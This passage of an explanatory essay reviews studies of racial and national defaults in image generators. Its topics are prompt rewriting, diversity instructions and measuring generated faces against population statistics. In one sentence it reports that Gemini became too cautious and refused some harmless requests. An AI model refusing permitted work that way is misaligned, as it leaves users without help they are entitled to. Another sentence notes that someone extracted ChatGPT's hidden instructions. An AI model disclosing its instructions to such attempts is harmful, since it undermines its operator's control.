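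Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" because the second phrase could refer to ethnicity. They followed the same rule for countries, so they tested "from the USA" but never "American". The two phrases may well produce different faces. Captions often contain "African American" and "Asian American", which share a word with "an American person" but not with "a person from the USA".

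### Oceania, Brazil and South Africa

The same study compared each continent with its countries. "A person from Oceania" had a similarity of 0.77 to "a person from Australia" and 0.74 to "a person from New Zealand", but only 0.31 to "a person from Papua New Guinea". Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion erases Indigenous peoples, whom they wrongly describe as the majority in Oceania. More than half of the region's people live in Australia, where few people are Indigenous, so a generator that drew the most typical resident of Oceania would draw someone who looked Australian. But Papua New Guinea has about a fifth of the region's people, so a representative sample of 50 faces would include around ten from there.

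The figure of 0.31 is also odd because "a person from Papua New Guinea" had that same similarity to both "a man from Papua New Guinea" and "a woman from Papua New Guinea". For Ethiopia, the corresponding similarities were 0.64 and 0.59. The Papua New Guinean pictures apparently had little in common with any others, even other pictures of Papua New Guineans. This could be an error or a peculiarity of one batch, and it makes the contrast with Australia less convincing.

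Brazil and South Africa are useful comparisons because their populations, like that of the United States, are racially diverse. Stable Diffusion's Brazilians resembled "a person from Latin America" (0.72) much more than "a person" (0.46), and its South Africans resembled "a person from Africa" (0.68) much more than "a person" (0.37). So the generator seems to have drawn both as typical of their regions. The scores don't show whether it drew White, Black and mixed Brazilians, none of whom are a majority in Brazil, or gave every Brazilian the same light brown skin. If it did the latter, "Brazilian" would have a fixed racial appearance, as "American" does, though a different one.

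Nationality words also affected how sexualized the pictures of women were. Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out some of the pictures of Latin American women, so Ghosh and Caliskan ran a program that detects sexualized pictures. Pictures of Venezuelan women had an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for Colombian, 0.62 for Mexican, 0.32 for American and 0.16 for British women. The sexualization mainly affected Latin American women, although the paper's title refers to women of color. Pictures of Ethiopian and Japanese women scored 0.14 and 0.13, lower than those of British women.

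### Cars, houses and war

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for images of an American man, an Ethiopian man and an Iraqi man, each with his car. The American's car was shiny and new, while the other two men's cars were broken or in bad condition. Without the car in the prompt, "an Ethiopian man" often produced men who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce images with soldiers or weapons.

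OpenAI's DALL-E similarly drew a more worn-down house beside "an African man" than beside "an American man". When one prompt asked for both men next to a house, it drew an American house in good condition. Stable Diffusion drew a simple hut or a broken structure for an African man even when the prompt included "fancy" or "mansion". Adding "wealthy" put the man in a suit but didn't change the house.

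Bianchi and colleagues show two random pictures as examples for most of these prompts, and say they chose striking cases to draw attention to the problem. We therefore don't know how often the model pictured an American man with a new car, and the study doesn't report how many of the American men looked White. The comparison between "African" and "American" is also uneven, because "African" refers to a continent and "American" usually refers to a country.

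The researchers could have classified 100 pictures of "an American man" by race with little extra work, because they already had a method for doing so. For pictures of people in ten occupations, they compared each face with the average CLIP embeddings of White, Black and Asian volunteers from the Chicago Face Database and assigned it to the closest group. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were White, while 56% of real American software developers identify as White. The method has no Latino category and again relies on CLIP.

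They also generated 100 pictures of various household objects with no place named and compared them with pictures of the same objects "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". The North American version was the closest match for 96% of the kitchens, 99% of the front doors and every backyard. Europe wasn't among the options, so "North American" may just mean "from a rich Western country" here. Still, if pictures with no place named already look American, adding "American" to a prompt may change little, which would fit the high similarity between "a person" and "a person from the USA".

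Later versions of Stable Diffusion kept some of these stereotypes and changed others. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen et al., 2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Its identity prompts were about "an African man" and his car, house or kitchen. Images from all three versions showed signs of poverty, though XL could partly separate "African" from "poor" when the prompt asked for wealth.

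For prompts without an identity, the typical face sometimes changed race from one version to the next. The phrase "illegal person", which in American usage suggests an immigrant, is the one closest to nationality:

| Version | Most common perceived race for "illegal person" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latino | 89.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Black | 62.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Asian | 67.3% |

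White people were never the most common group, so all three versions associated the unwelcome foreigner with not being White. But the most common group changed between versions, so a result about "American" from one version of a generator may not hold for the next.

### Traditional dress in 206 countries

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025), the largest recent comparison of nationalities, examines clothing. It used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to draw people from 206 countries doing five ordinary things: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffeeshop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. The prompts used the form "from [country]", and each model drew one picture per country and activity, for a total of 2,060. Pictures were then labeled if anyone in them wore traditional clothing.

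Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the pictures, and was somewhat more common in DALL-E 3 (31.1%) than in Gemini (25.7%). The share varied much more by region, with 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In Gemini's cooking pictures, 19 of the 21 Middle Eastern and North African couples wore traditional clothes. In 15.9% of the jogging and soccer pictures, someone wore robes, a suit or other clothes impractical for exercise.

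Each combination has only one picture, so there is very little data for any single country. The United States accounts for only ten of the 2,060 pictures. Alsudais regenerated a few combinations that had shown impractical traditional clothing. In one of these checks, nine of ten new pictures showed it again, so at least the strongest stereotypes seem stable. The regional averages are more reliable because they are based on many more pictures.

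The study doesn't label race, so it doesn't show whether the Americans looked White. It does show that clothing marks some nationalities more than others, since people from some countries appear in ordinary modern clothes while others wear national costume even when jogging. The measure can also miss stereotypes of Americans, because a person labeling pictures would probably not call a T-shirt and a baseball cap traditional, even though they are as typical of one country's culture as a robe is of another's.

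Alsudais also tested programs that score how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing, although no prompt had specified it. GPT-4.1 mini gave them an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for the rest. This difference depended on the prompt naming the country. When it didn't, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional clothing, and CLIP's results were mixed.

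A similar preference could affect faces when developers use such scores to filter training data, but Alsudais didn't test this. Prompt rewriting may also have contributed to the costumes, along with the generator and the scorers, because DALL-E 3 rewrites each prompt before generating an image and often added the word "traditional".

### The default face in newer generators

By 2026, commercial generators drew far more realistic people, but the default person still looked White. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available on January 28, 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 images per prompt, and the program DeepFace classified the faces.

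| Perceived race (DeepFace) | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |

Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image drew men 70.6% of the time, so their near-total match on race didn't come from drawing the same default person in every respect. The prompt's wording also affected the gender of the people drawn much more than their race. GPT Image drew men in 99.2% of pictures for "a human being" but in 27.5% for "someone".

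Automatic race labels are less reliable than gender labels. When Wu and colleagues ran the classifiers DeepFace and FairFace on pictures from Stable Diffusion, they agreed on race for only 55.75% of the faces. For gender, FairFace and a third program agreed 91.88% of the time. Wu and colleagues used human annotators to settle the disagreements about race, whereas Balestrio relied on DeepFace alone.

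The skin measurements are a reason to doubt the figure for Gemini. Balestrio corrected the pictures for lighting and matched the skin to the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). For "a person", the average was 5.14 for Gemini and 3.52 for GPT Image. Some of the faces in Gemini's pictures that DeepFace called White might therefore look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. Balestrio suggests another explanation, that the skin measured as darker because Gemini drew mostly women and often gave them blush and warm makeup. For GPT Image, the skin measurements are consistent with the classifier's results.

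The default face isn't always White. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the generator Hunyuan drew about 90% Asian faces when the prompt named no group. Another generator, SANA, produced very young White women in more than 60% of its pictures for similar prompts. Hunyuan's faces are no more varied than those from the American products, but they show that the typical face depends on how developers build and train a model, not on the word "person" itself.

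### Testing the word itself

Balestrio and *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* counted perceived race but tested no prompt with "American". Wolfe and Caliskan and Bianchi and colleagues used the word but reported no racial count of the faces it produced. These studies therefore did not test GPT Image 1.5, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, Hunyuan or SANA on "American". For DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Alsudais measured only the clothing of people "from" a country. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) comes closer to a racial count for "American", testing Google's Imagen 4 Fast and two other generators with prompts that name US places.

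A direct test would compare the share of White faces generated for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of an American person". Adding "a German person", "a Brazilian person" and "a Japanese person" would show whether a strong racial default is specific to "American" or common to nationality words. Including "a person from the United States" would also help, since most later studies used that form.

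Such a test needs more pictures than most of these studies generated. If both White shares are around 96%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 percentage points with 50 pictures per prompt and about 3 with 400.

The high default also limits what the test could find in some models. GPT Image 1.5 already draws White people 96.9% of the time, so "American" can raise that share by at most 3.1 points. A result of 97% for "an American person" would mean the word had added almost nothing, even though it would look like a very strong association between "American" and White. The share could also fall if pictures captioned "American" show a wider mix of people than pictures whose captions mention no nationality.

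Hunyuan would be a more informative model to test because White faces are rare in its default pictures. If the prompt "an American person" made most of its faces White, the word "American" would have to be the cause.

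## Hidden prompt rewriting and diversity instructions

A test like that, on Hunyuan or any other generator, works only if the image model receives only the words "an American person". Many commercial systems rewrite the prompt first. If the rewritten prompt includes a White woman with blonde hair, the picture is weak evidence of what the image model associates with "American".

### How a short request becomes a long prompt

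According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT users ask for a picture in ordinary language, and GPT-4 writes the prompt that goes to DALL-E 3. When the request is vague, GPT-4 fills in details to make the picture more compelling. It also removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects in generic terms.

The added details can include race. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these rewrites for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. In one, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Google's Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair on a beach at sunset, and did not mention race.

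A rewriter can also turn a nationality into a racial label. When Alsudais asked DALL-E 3 for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt described "a Middle-Eastern couple" in traditional Saudi clothes. In that study, the rewritten prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the images that showed traditional clothing and 16.6% of those that didn't.

The chance of getting a White face therefore depends on two models:

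P(White face | prompt) = sum over all rewrites of P(rewrite | prompt) × P(White face | rewrite)

Suppose one system's rewriter never mentions race, and its image model draws White faces 60% of the time. Another system's rewriter specifies a White person 60% of the time and someone of another race 40% of the time, and its image model always draws the specified race. Both systems produce the same share of White faces. Retraining the image model on different photographs could change that share in the first system but not in the second.

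A researcher needs the rewritten text to tell the two apart. OpenAI and Google return it through their APIs (the interfaces other software uses to call a model) but don't show it in their ordinary web interfaces. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system too, but around March 2026 xAI began returning an empty field instead of the rewrite.

### How much a country's name changes the rewrite

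Urman and colleagues started with 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language. They sent all 8,960 prompts, including the originals, to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

Their markedness score applies to places the idea that writers name what departs from an assumed norm. It compares the rewrite of a prompt that names a place with the rewrite of the same prompt without one:

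markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewrite without a place, rewrite with a place)

A score of 0 means that naming the place made no difference to the embedding of the rewrite. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom was second lowest, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries scored nearly as high. So when a prompt names no country, the rewriters already describe something close to an American scene.

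Language may explain part of the ranking. The baseline, American and British prompts were all in English, whereas GPT Image 1.5 returned more than half of its rewrites in other languages, and the researchers had to translate those back. But language can't explain all of it, because Germany scored lower than Australia and India, whose prompts were also in English.

The scores also lack a baseline. A language model that rewrites "a living room" twice will write two different descriptions, so even identical prompts would score above 0. If identical prompts scored about 0.2, naming the United States would have almost no effect in the system with the lowest score. The researchers requested up to five pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3, so they may already have the data to calculate the baseline for that system.

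### What the study implies about race

The study did not count racial words in the rewrites or classify the faces in the pictures. Its prompts describe scenes, many of which need no people, and they say "in" a country without giving anyone's nationality, so the study is indirect evidence about "American".

The most relevant evidence is a list of the words the rewriters added unusually often for each place. For the United States, DALL-E 3's list includes "suburban", "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". Across all the systems' top ten words for the United States, only "ethnicity" (GPT Image 1.5) and "hispanic" (Imagen 4) are connected with race or ethnicity. DALL-E 3's top ten for China names six ethnic groups, including Han, Uighur and Tibetan.

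The rewriters may give Americans a race more often than the list indicates, because the list favors words that are common for one place and rare for the others. If a rewriter added "Caucasian" to prompts about the United States and a dozen European countries, the word would not stand out for any of them.

A researcher could test this directly and cheaply by sending "an American person" and a few comparison prompts to one of these APIs several hundred times each, then counting the racial words in the rewrites. This would not require looking at any pictures.

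### Original and rewritten prompts on the same image model

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewrites change the pictures. They took prompts that GPT Image 1.5's rewriter had revised and gave the original and revised versions to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all the settings the same, so any systematic difference had to come from the text. The test covered only the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Another model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

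The rewritten prompts produced pictures with many more national clichés. In descriptions of Flux's American scenes, the word "suburban" rose from 1.8% with the original prompts to 12.9% with the rewritten ones. For British scenes, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, rose from 11.7% to 39.8%. India was a partial exception, because the image models included items such as bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts.

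The overall markedness of the American pictures also rose, from a median of 0.529 to 0.627 in Flux and from 0.601 to 0.647 in SDXL. These figures are weaker evidence than the counts of particular words, because the researchers seem to have compared both sets with pictures from the original prompts that named no place. If so, any added detail, even rain or a sunset, could raise the score.

The experiment shows that rewriting can change a picture's content, but it doesn't show that rewriting is the main source of stereotypes. In the commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also distinctive in the rewrites. The image models probably added much of the rest.

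### OpenAI's diversity measures

Developers have also used this stage to make the people in generated images more diverse. On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed how the model handles prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the images to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It said it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not say what the technique was.

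OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gives no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't mention nationality. "American" specifies neither race nor gender, so the stated rule would also have applied to "an American firefighter". The system might therefore have drawn Americans with the racial mix of the world's population.

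OpenAI disclosed more about its method for DALL-E 3. In an early trial, the people pictured tended to be White, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to ask for more diverse people. It scored several approaches by how well the rewrites followed its guidelines. Changing ChatGPT's standing instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the rewritten prompt raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because it was faster and simpler.

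OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own or go against what the user wanted. It said early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. It also said the resulting mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any," culture or region.

A racial word can also affect people it wasn't meant for. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar. It gave no race for the woman, but DALL-E 3 drew her as Asian too. This didn't happen when the guitarist was African.

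In December 2023, the philosopher Derek Leben extracted a set of ChatGPT's hidden instructions. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), the instructions directed the model to specify the gender and ancestry of people in pictures, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later. If the model chose with equal probability among five ancestries, one of them White, about 20% of the people would be White whether the prompt said "an American person" or "a Nigerian person".

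### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and suspended images of people about three weeks later. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes historically inaccurate images showing people of various ethnicities, often with few or no White people. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) cites the best-known example, images of dark-skinned German soldiers from 1943.

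Requests for present-day nationalities also caused complaints. That week, The Verge reported on posts by a former Google employee in which requests for "an American woman" and "a Swedish woman" returned mostly or only women of color. People post the results that annoy them, so these examples don't show how often such results occurred. If every face had an independent 56% chance of being White, close to the White non-Hispanic share of the US population, a set of four would include no White woman about 4% of the time.

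Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on February 23. Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the bias in some responses was "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better testing.

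Google's explanation doesn't mention "American" or any other nationality, and "tuned" could refer to changes to the model's weights, to the rewriting of prompts, or to both. The episode is therefore good evidence about what a diversity measure can do, but not about prompt rewriting in particular.

### A race can be settled without being mentioned

A rule that varies race whenever a prompt doesn't mention it treats "a firefighter" and "a signer of the Declaration of Independence" alike. A firefighter can be of any race, so varying race between pictures corrects a default that would otherwise make nearly every firefighter White. But the signers were all White, so varying their race makes the picture false.

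The prompt "an American person" falls between those two cases. It doesn't settle the race of any one person, so no single face can be wrong the way a Black signer would be. But it does give information about the racial mix across many pictures, and an instruction to show every race in equal numbers discards that information.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much diversity instructions reduce the factual accuracy of historical images. They collected 756 cases of groups of people in real events and used Wikipedia to determine the race or gender of those involved. They then had DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion draw each group with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". They used the FairFace classifier to sort the faces into seven racial categories.

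| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Score for the most common race | Racial groups shown beyond the true number |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 1.3 |
| With an instruction (two wordings) | about 72% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| With an instruction and retrieved facts | 78.2% to 81.1% | 1.0 |

The drop from 77.4% to 72% is larger than it looks because the score checks all seven categories separately, so a picture with the wrong most common race still gets five of them right, or 71%. If every picture and every real group had exactly one most common race, these scores would mean that DALL-E 3 got it right in about 21% of the pictures without the instruction and about 3% with it. Ties make this only a rough estimate, but DALL-E 3 was clearly unreliable on history even without the diversity instruction.

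The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add that information to the prompt. DALL-E 3 then did slightly better than it had with no instruction. This is also a form of rewriting, so the problem with the diversity instruction was that it ignored the context.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a similar test on prompts whose subjects should all look alike, such as "the founding fathers". DALL-E 3 drew the expected characteristics 92% of the time and GPT-4o's image generator 97%. OpenAI also gives the example "a stereotypical Indian person", which it considers specific enough to have a predictable race. "Indian" is both a nationality and one of the racial categories in OpenAI's results, so for this word OpenAI expects the model to use nationality as a proxy for race. The addendum gives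 no result for "American".

### What OpenAI reported in 2025 and 2026

The same addendum has the most detailed figures on race that OpenAI has published for its image generators. The company prompted DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o with phrases such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", then used an automated evaluation to classify the people in the pictures.

| Perceived race | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
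| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 as a tool that a chat model calls, so the 90% probably reflects ChatGPT's rewriting as well as the image model. Any diversity instructions that remained by 2025 evidently left most people White. But only two months earlier, DALL-E 3's API had rewritten "a family" to include five races. Either that rewrite was unusual, or the API and ChatGPT handled prompts differently.

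GPT-4o's images were more racially varied than DALL-E 3's mostly because the share of Black people rose by 19 points, while the White share fell by 23. The combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4%. When OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, 85% of the prompts produced more than one race in GPT-4o, compared with 52% in DALL-E 3.

OpenAI also measured how evenly the races were spread, on a scale from 0 (all one race) to 1 (all equally common). GPT-4o scored 0.36 and DALL-E 3 scored 0.13. The same formula gives about 0.53 for GPT-4o's overall mix in the table. The 0.36 is probably an average over single prompts. If so, some of the variety comes from differences between prompts, and GPT-4o may still tend to show people with a particular job or trait as one race.

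The company planned to improve these results by including more diverse examples in post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior. It eventually wanted to adapt pictures to the user's location when the prompt didn't specify people's appearance, so "a doctor" would produce a different mix of people for users in Tokyo than for users in Chicago.

Later results don't show steady progress. In January 2026, Balestrio's tests of the newer GPT Image 1.5 found 96.9% White faces for prompts such as "a person". The prompts and classifier differed from those behind the 67% figure from 2025, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's models got worse, but that figure doesn't describe all their later output.

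OpenAI's next two reports have no comparable figures on the race or gender of the people the models draw by default. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing, which gives the system more opportunity to add details the user didn't request. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited pictures.

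The systems that outsiders have tested are going out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that GPT Image 1.5 was no longer OpenAI's default by the time of Images 2.0, and that OpenAI declined to say what kind of architecture the new model has.

Hidden instructions unrelated to diversity can also increase bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators in which a language model reads the prompt along with a default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. These generators followed prompts more closely than older ones but had a larger demographic skew, and the Chinese model Qwen-Image was the most skewed. Removing the system prompt substantially reduced the number of demographic terms the researchers could recover from the language model's version of a neutral prompt.

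### Corrections outside the prompt

Developers can also change the training data, the model's weights or the way it samples pictures. OpenAI tried changing the training data for DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering the training pictures had created or amplified demographic biases, and that the company tried to keep the filtered model from being more biased than an unfiltered one. This left the bias of the original collection in place. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

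A new version of a model can produce darker skin on average by giving everyone in a group much the same skin tone. Wilson and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatized identities, such as having a mental illness or using drugs, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. In the newest, Stable Diffusion XL, skin tones were 13.5% darker on average than in the earlier versions, but about 30% less varied. The developers hadn't set out to correct skin tone, so this doesn't show what deliberate retraining would do.

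The fall from 90% to 67% White between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o is the largest improvement in these sources, but GPT-4o was a new kind of image model, and OpenAI didn't separate the effects of the model's architecture, training data and handling of prompts.

Developers can also intervene during sampling. When DALL-E 3 produces a sexual image that nobody requested, OpenAI's system generates the image again while a classifier steers it away from sexual content. On a set of difficult prompts, this reduced the rate of unrequested sexual images to 0.7%. A classifier for perceived race could steer faces in a similar way without altering the prompt. But Wu and colleagues found that such classifiers often disagree about generated faces, so the steering would often be wrong.

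Rewriting is much easier to change than a model's weights, and outsiders can inspect the text when it is available, but it can have strange side effects. To reduce stereotyping, *DebiasPI* (2025) gave DALL-E 3 prompts with lists of races, or of races and genders. In 93 of 200 cases, DALL-E 3 drew two panels showing a person before and after career success, and sometimes the person's race or gender changed between them. In the 14 pictures where the skin tone differed, the person always had lighter skin after succeeding.

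Rewriting can also make it harder to get a particular picture. Popular AI describes a Microsoft Research study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on this task. This loss came from rewriting in general, not from diversity instructions.

### Changing a request without telling the user

Many users object more to a system changing their request without telling them than to any particular mix of faces. Popular AI collected complaints that include one from July 2022, by someone making a storyboard whose characters changed ethnicity between pictures. In January 2024, a developer asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with her friends, and the rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities. The developer asked how to leave ethnicity unspecified. These are individual reports, so they don't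 show how common the problem was.

Defenders of rewriting can reply that a picture of Kate and her friends has to give them some appearance. If the rewriter doesn't mention race, the image model's training determines it, and early DALL-E 3 usually depicted people as White. Leaving the prompt unchanged therefore isn't neutral and doesn't leave the choice to the user.

This reply is convincing when the prompt leaves race open and the user wants only one picture. It doesn't work for the storyboard, where the later pictures of a character should match the first. It also doesn't justify overriding a user who has named a race. OpenAI accepts this last point and says its model should follow such requests even when the result is historically inaccurate.

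The need to choose an appearance also doesn't justify hiding the choice. OpenAI and Google already return the rewritten prompt to programmers, so their apps could show it to all users and let them edit it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes rewriting prompts towards a stated demographic target that the user selects, such as the US population or the world's. Someone who asked for "an American person" could then see which racial mix the system was using and choose another.

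## Comparing generated faces with population statistics

To check whether a generator's faces match a particular racial mix, researchers choose prompts, generate many pictures for each, sort the faces by perceived race and measure how far the resulting shares are from those in a chosen reference distribution. Their choices can change the result a good deal.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose a generator draws 100 people for one prompt, and we compare them with an invented reference distribution, close to the US population, in which Hispanic people are a separate group.

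| Perceived race | Generated | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| Black | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Asian | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The usual measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares P and Q:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The differences add up to 64 percentage points, so the distance is 0.32. The formula halves the sum because each extra picture in one group is also missing from another, and the sum counts it both times. For the shares to match, 32 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group.

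Errors in different directions can produce the same distance. A generator that drew 26 White, 28 Black, 14 Asian, 28 Hispanic and 4 other people would also score 0.32. Small groups also have little effect on the score. A generator that never drew an Asian person but kept the other groups roughly in proportion would score only 0.06. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representations for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung et al. (2025) propose measuring the worst deviation across a chosen set of groups, which can include combinations such as older Asian women. To show the exclusion of a small group, I expect it would be clearer to divide the group's share of the generated faces by its share of the population.

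Chance also produces some distance. Even a generator that matched the reference distribution exactly would score about 0.07 on average with 100 pictures and about 0.2 with ten. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), the number of pictures needed grows with the number of categories and the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

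The choice of reference can determine whether a change to a model counts as an improvement. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for balancing the demographics of generated people, aims for 20% in each of five racial groups. Human labelers judged 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL without the method and 50 with it. The White share fell from 68% to 16%, while the Black share rose from 3% to 32%. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.48 to about 0.16, but the distance from the invented US reference above, with Indian people counted as Asian, rose from 0.15 to about 0.57.

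Comparing generated faces with the world population is harder because no global statistics on race exist. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei and colleagues built a reference by assigning most countries to a single race. For example, they counted Europe as White and Sub-Saharan Africa as Black, but used census data for mixed countries such as the United States. Their reference therefore also uses nationality as a proxy for race. It puts the White share of the world population at around 11%. Seven of the eight generators they tested had racial distances between 0.23 and 0.74 from this reference, and the eighth was further away. Western generators such as FLUX and SANA were closer to US and European populations than to the world reference.

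### An audit with US places, occupations and surnames

The most detailed comparison with US statistics is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, which Nia Mucher and four colleagues at the University of Virginia published in November 2026. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Their 150 prompts were split evenly among "a person from" a US place, "a person who works as" a given job, and "a person with the last name" followed by a surname. For each racial group, they picked places, jobs and names in which that group is heavily represented. Every prompt also asked for a plain, ID-style photograph of one person looking at the camera.

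Each model generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each face as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other. For each prompt, the researchers compared the results with the actual racial and ethnic makeup of people in that place, in that job or with that surname. The surname figures come from the 2010 census, and the place and job figures from surveys in the 2020s.

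| Average total variation distance | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux and Imagen are effectively tied. The published confidence intervals are only about 0.01 wide, but they seem to account for random variation in the generated images and not for the choice of prompts. Distances varied so much between prompts that, if the 150 prompts had been a random sample, the margin of error on each overall average would be nearly 0.03. Even with that margin, Stable Diffusion is clearly further from the population statistics.

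All three models drew too few Black people. Flux and Imagen drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people for some jobs, including chief executive and actor, but too few for nail technician. Its mix looked more like the world's population than the US population, so its large distance from the US figures doesn't mean it had the strongest White default.

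Imagen's results for Black people are the most extreme. Gemini classified only 172 of the generated faces as Black, about 1% of Imagen's pictures, and Black people were underrepresented for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. The gaps were largest for surnames and places that are more than 40% Black. For "a person from Baltimore", a city where most residents are Black, Imagen greatly overrepresented White people.

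The models did best with surnames that strongly indicate one national origin. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every model's distance from the population statistics was below 0.1. But all of them drew too few Black people for "Charles", which is more common among Black Americans than many English surnames but doesn't indicate one origin. Models that do well with distinctive surnames can therefore still do badly with a word that leaves several ancestries possible, as "American" does.

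None of the audit's 150 prompts contains the word "American". "A person from Baltimore" may lead a model to draw on pictures of Baltimore. A model can also track differences between places, as CLIP did when it ranked portraits by state, and still have a separate association with "American". The audit has no plain "a person" prompt, so it can't show how much naming a US place changes the faces. Mucher and colleagues chose the fast version of each model to save money, and the slower versions might score differently.

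### The legal reason for using proxies

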